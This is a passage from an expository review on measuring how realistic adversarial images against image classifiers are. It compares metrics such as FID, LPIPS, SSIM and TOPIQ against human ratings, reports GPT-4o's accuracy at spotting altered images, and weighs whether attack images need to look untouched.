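FID runs two sets of images through the Inception classifier and compares the averages *μ* and covariances Σ of its internal features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

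LPIPS runs two images through a neural network and adds up the differences between their features at each position, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

SSIM compares the average brightness *μ*, variance σ² and covariance σ₁₂ of two images in small windows, where *c₁* and *c₂* are small constants that prevent division by zero:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

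None of these formulas uses the intended class. Swapping the intended classes of all the basenji and beagle images in a set would leave FID unchanged. LPIPS and SSIM can stay close to their ideal values even when changing a few pixels turns a 7 into a 1.

LPIPS and SSIM also need an original to compare against, so they don't apply to images generated from scratch. SSIM is usually computed on greyscale versions of the images, so an attack that changes colours but not lightness can turn a face green without changing the SSIM score. Shifting the whole image slightly can lower SSIM a lot, even though people wouldn't notice the shift. SSIM also falls when a diffusion model merely reconstructs a photograph. LPIPS is a poor test of attacks such as IDATA that include it in their loss, because the attack may find changes that people can see but LPIPS doesn't detect.

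FID's weakness is that it needs many images. Fazlija and colleagues used the same formula with features from DINOv2, a newer network. They also calculated a kernel distance, which compares the same features differently. Lower is better for both measures. The number of images depends on the success rates.

| Attack | Attack images, approximate | FID-style distance | Kernel distance | Difference in human ratings |
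|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 1.11 |

By the FID-style distance, Natural Color Fool is the best attack and AdvPP the worst, the reverse of people's judgments. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such measures don't match human perception. But the distance also falls as the number of images rises, with only cAdv out of order. FID-style distances are known to be too high for small samples, and 241 images are far too few to estimate the covariances of hundreds of features. Sample size may therefore explain much of the reversal. The kernel distance, whose usual estimate doesn't have this bias, ranks SemanticAdv and AdvPP best. But it still gives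 Natural Color Fool a better score than ACA and DiffAttack, so it isn't reliable either.

Measures that compare each altered image with its original did somewhat better, but not well. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them. TOPIQ, a neural network that predicts image quality, was the most consistent. Even so, its rank correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and it was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

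Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with much the same instructions as the participants. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and recognised 89% to 95% of the images from the colour attacks and DiffAttack as modified. It recognised only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found harder. Checking nearly 3,000 images costs about $5, so GPT-4o is useful for a first look. They didn't test newer models.

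A language model could also help to check the class. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time, and rejected it otherwise. Such a model is therefore useful as a second check but unreliable on its own, particularly as an attack image might fool it too.

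### Whether an attack has to look untouched

The strongest objection to SCOOTER's standard is that a visibly altered image can still be dangerous. The organisers of the 2021 competition, Chen and colleagues, argue that real attackers can make large, visible changes as long as people still see the same content. Drivers will stop at a stop sign covered in stickers, but a self-driving car may misread the sign and fail to stop. For this kind of attack, the image must still belong to its class but doesn't have to look real. Fazlija and colleagues' results disprove the claim that people can't see the changes, but they don't show that the attacks are harmless.

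Realism matters more when a person looks at the image before it has any effect. A moderator who sees a bright red lizard may remove the image or look for other uploads from the same account. In a fully automatic system, the image may cause harm before anyone sees it.

Looking real also matters when the classifier is allowed to abstain. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, a defender could refuse every strange-looking image, so a crude attack would fail even if the image's class was obvious. The drawback of refusing depends on how many ordinary images the software would also reject as strange. The contest let defenders abstain on 20% of ordinary images, which might be acceptable for a photo archive with human staff but not for software that controls a car's brakes.
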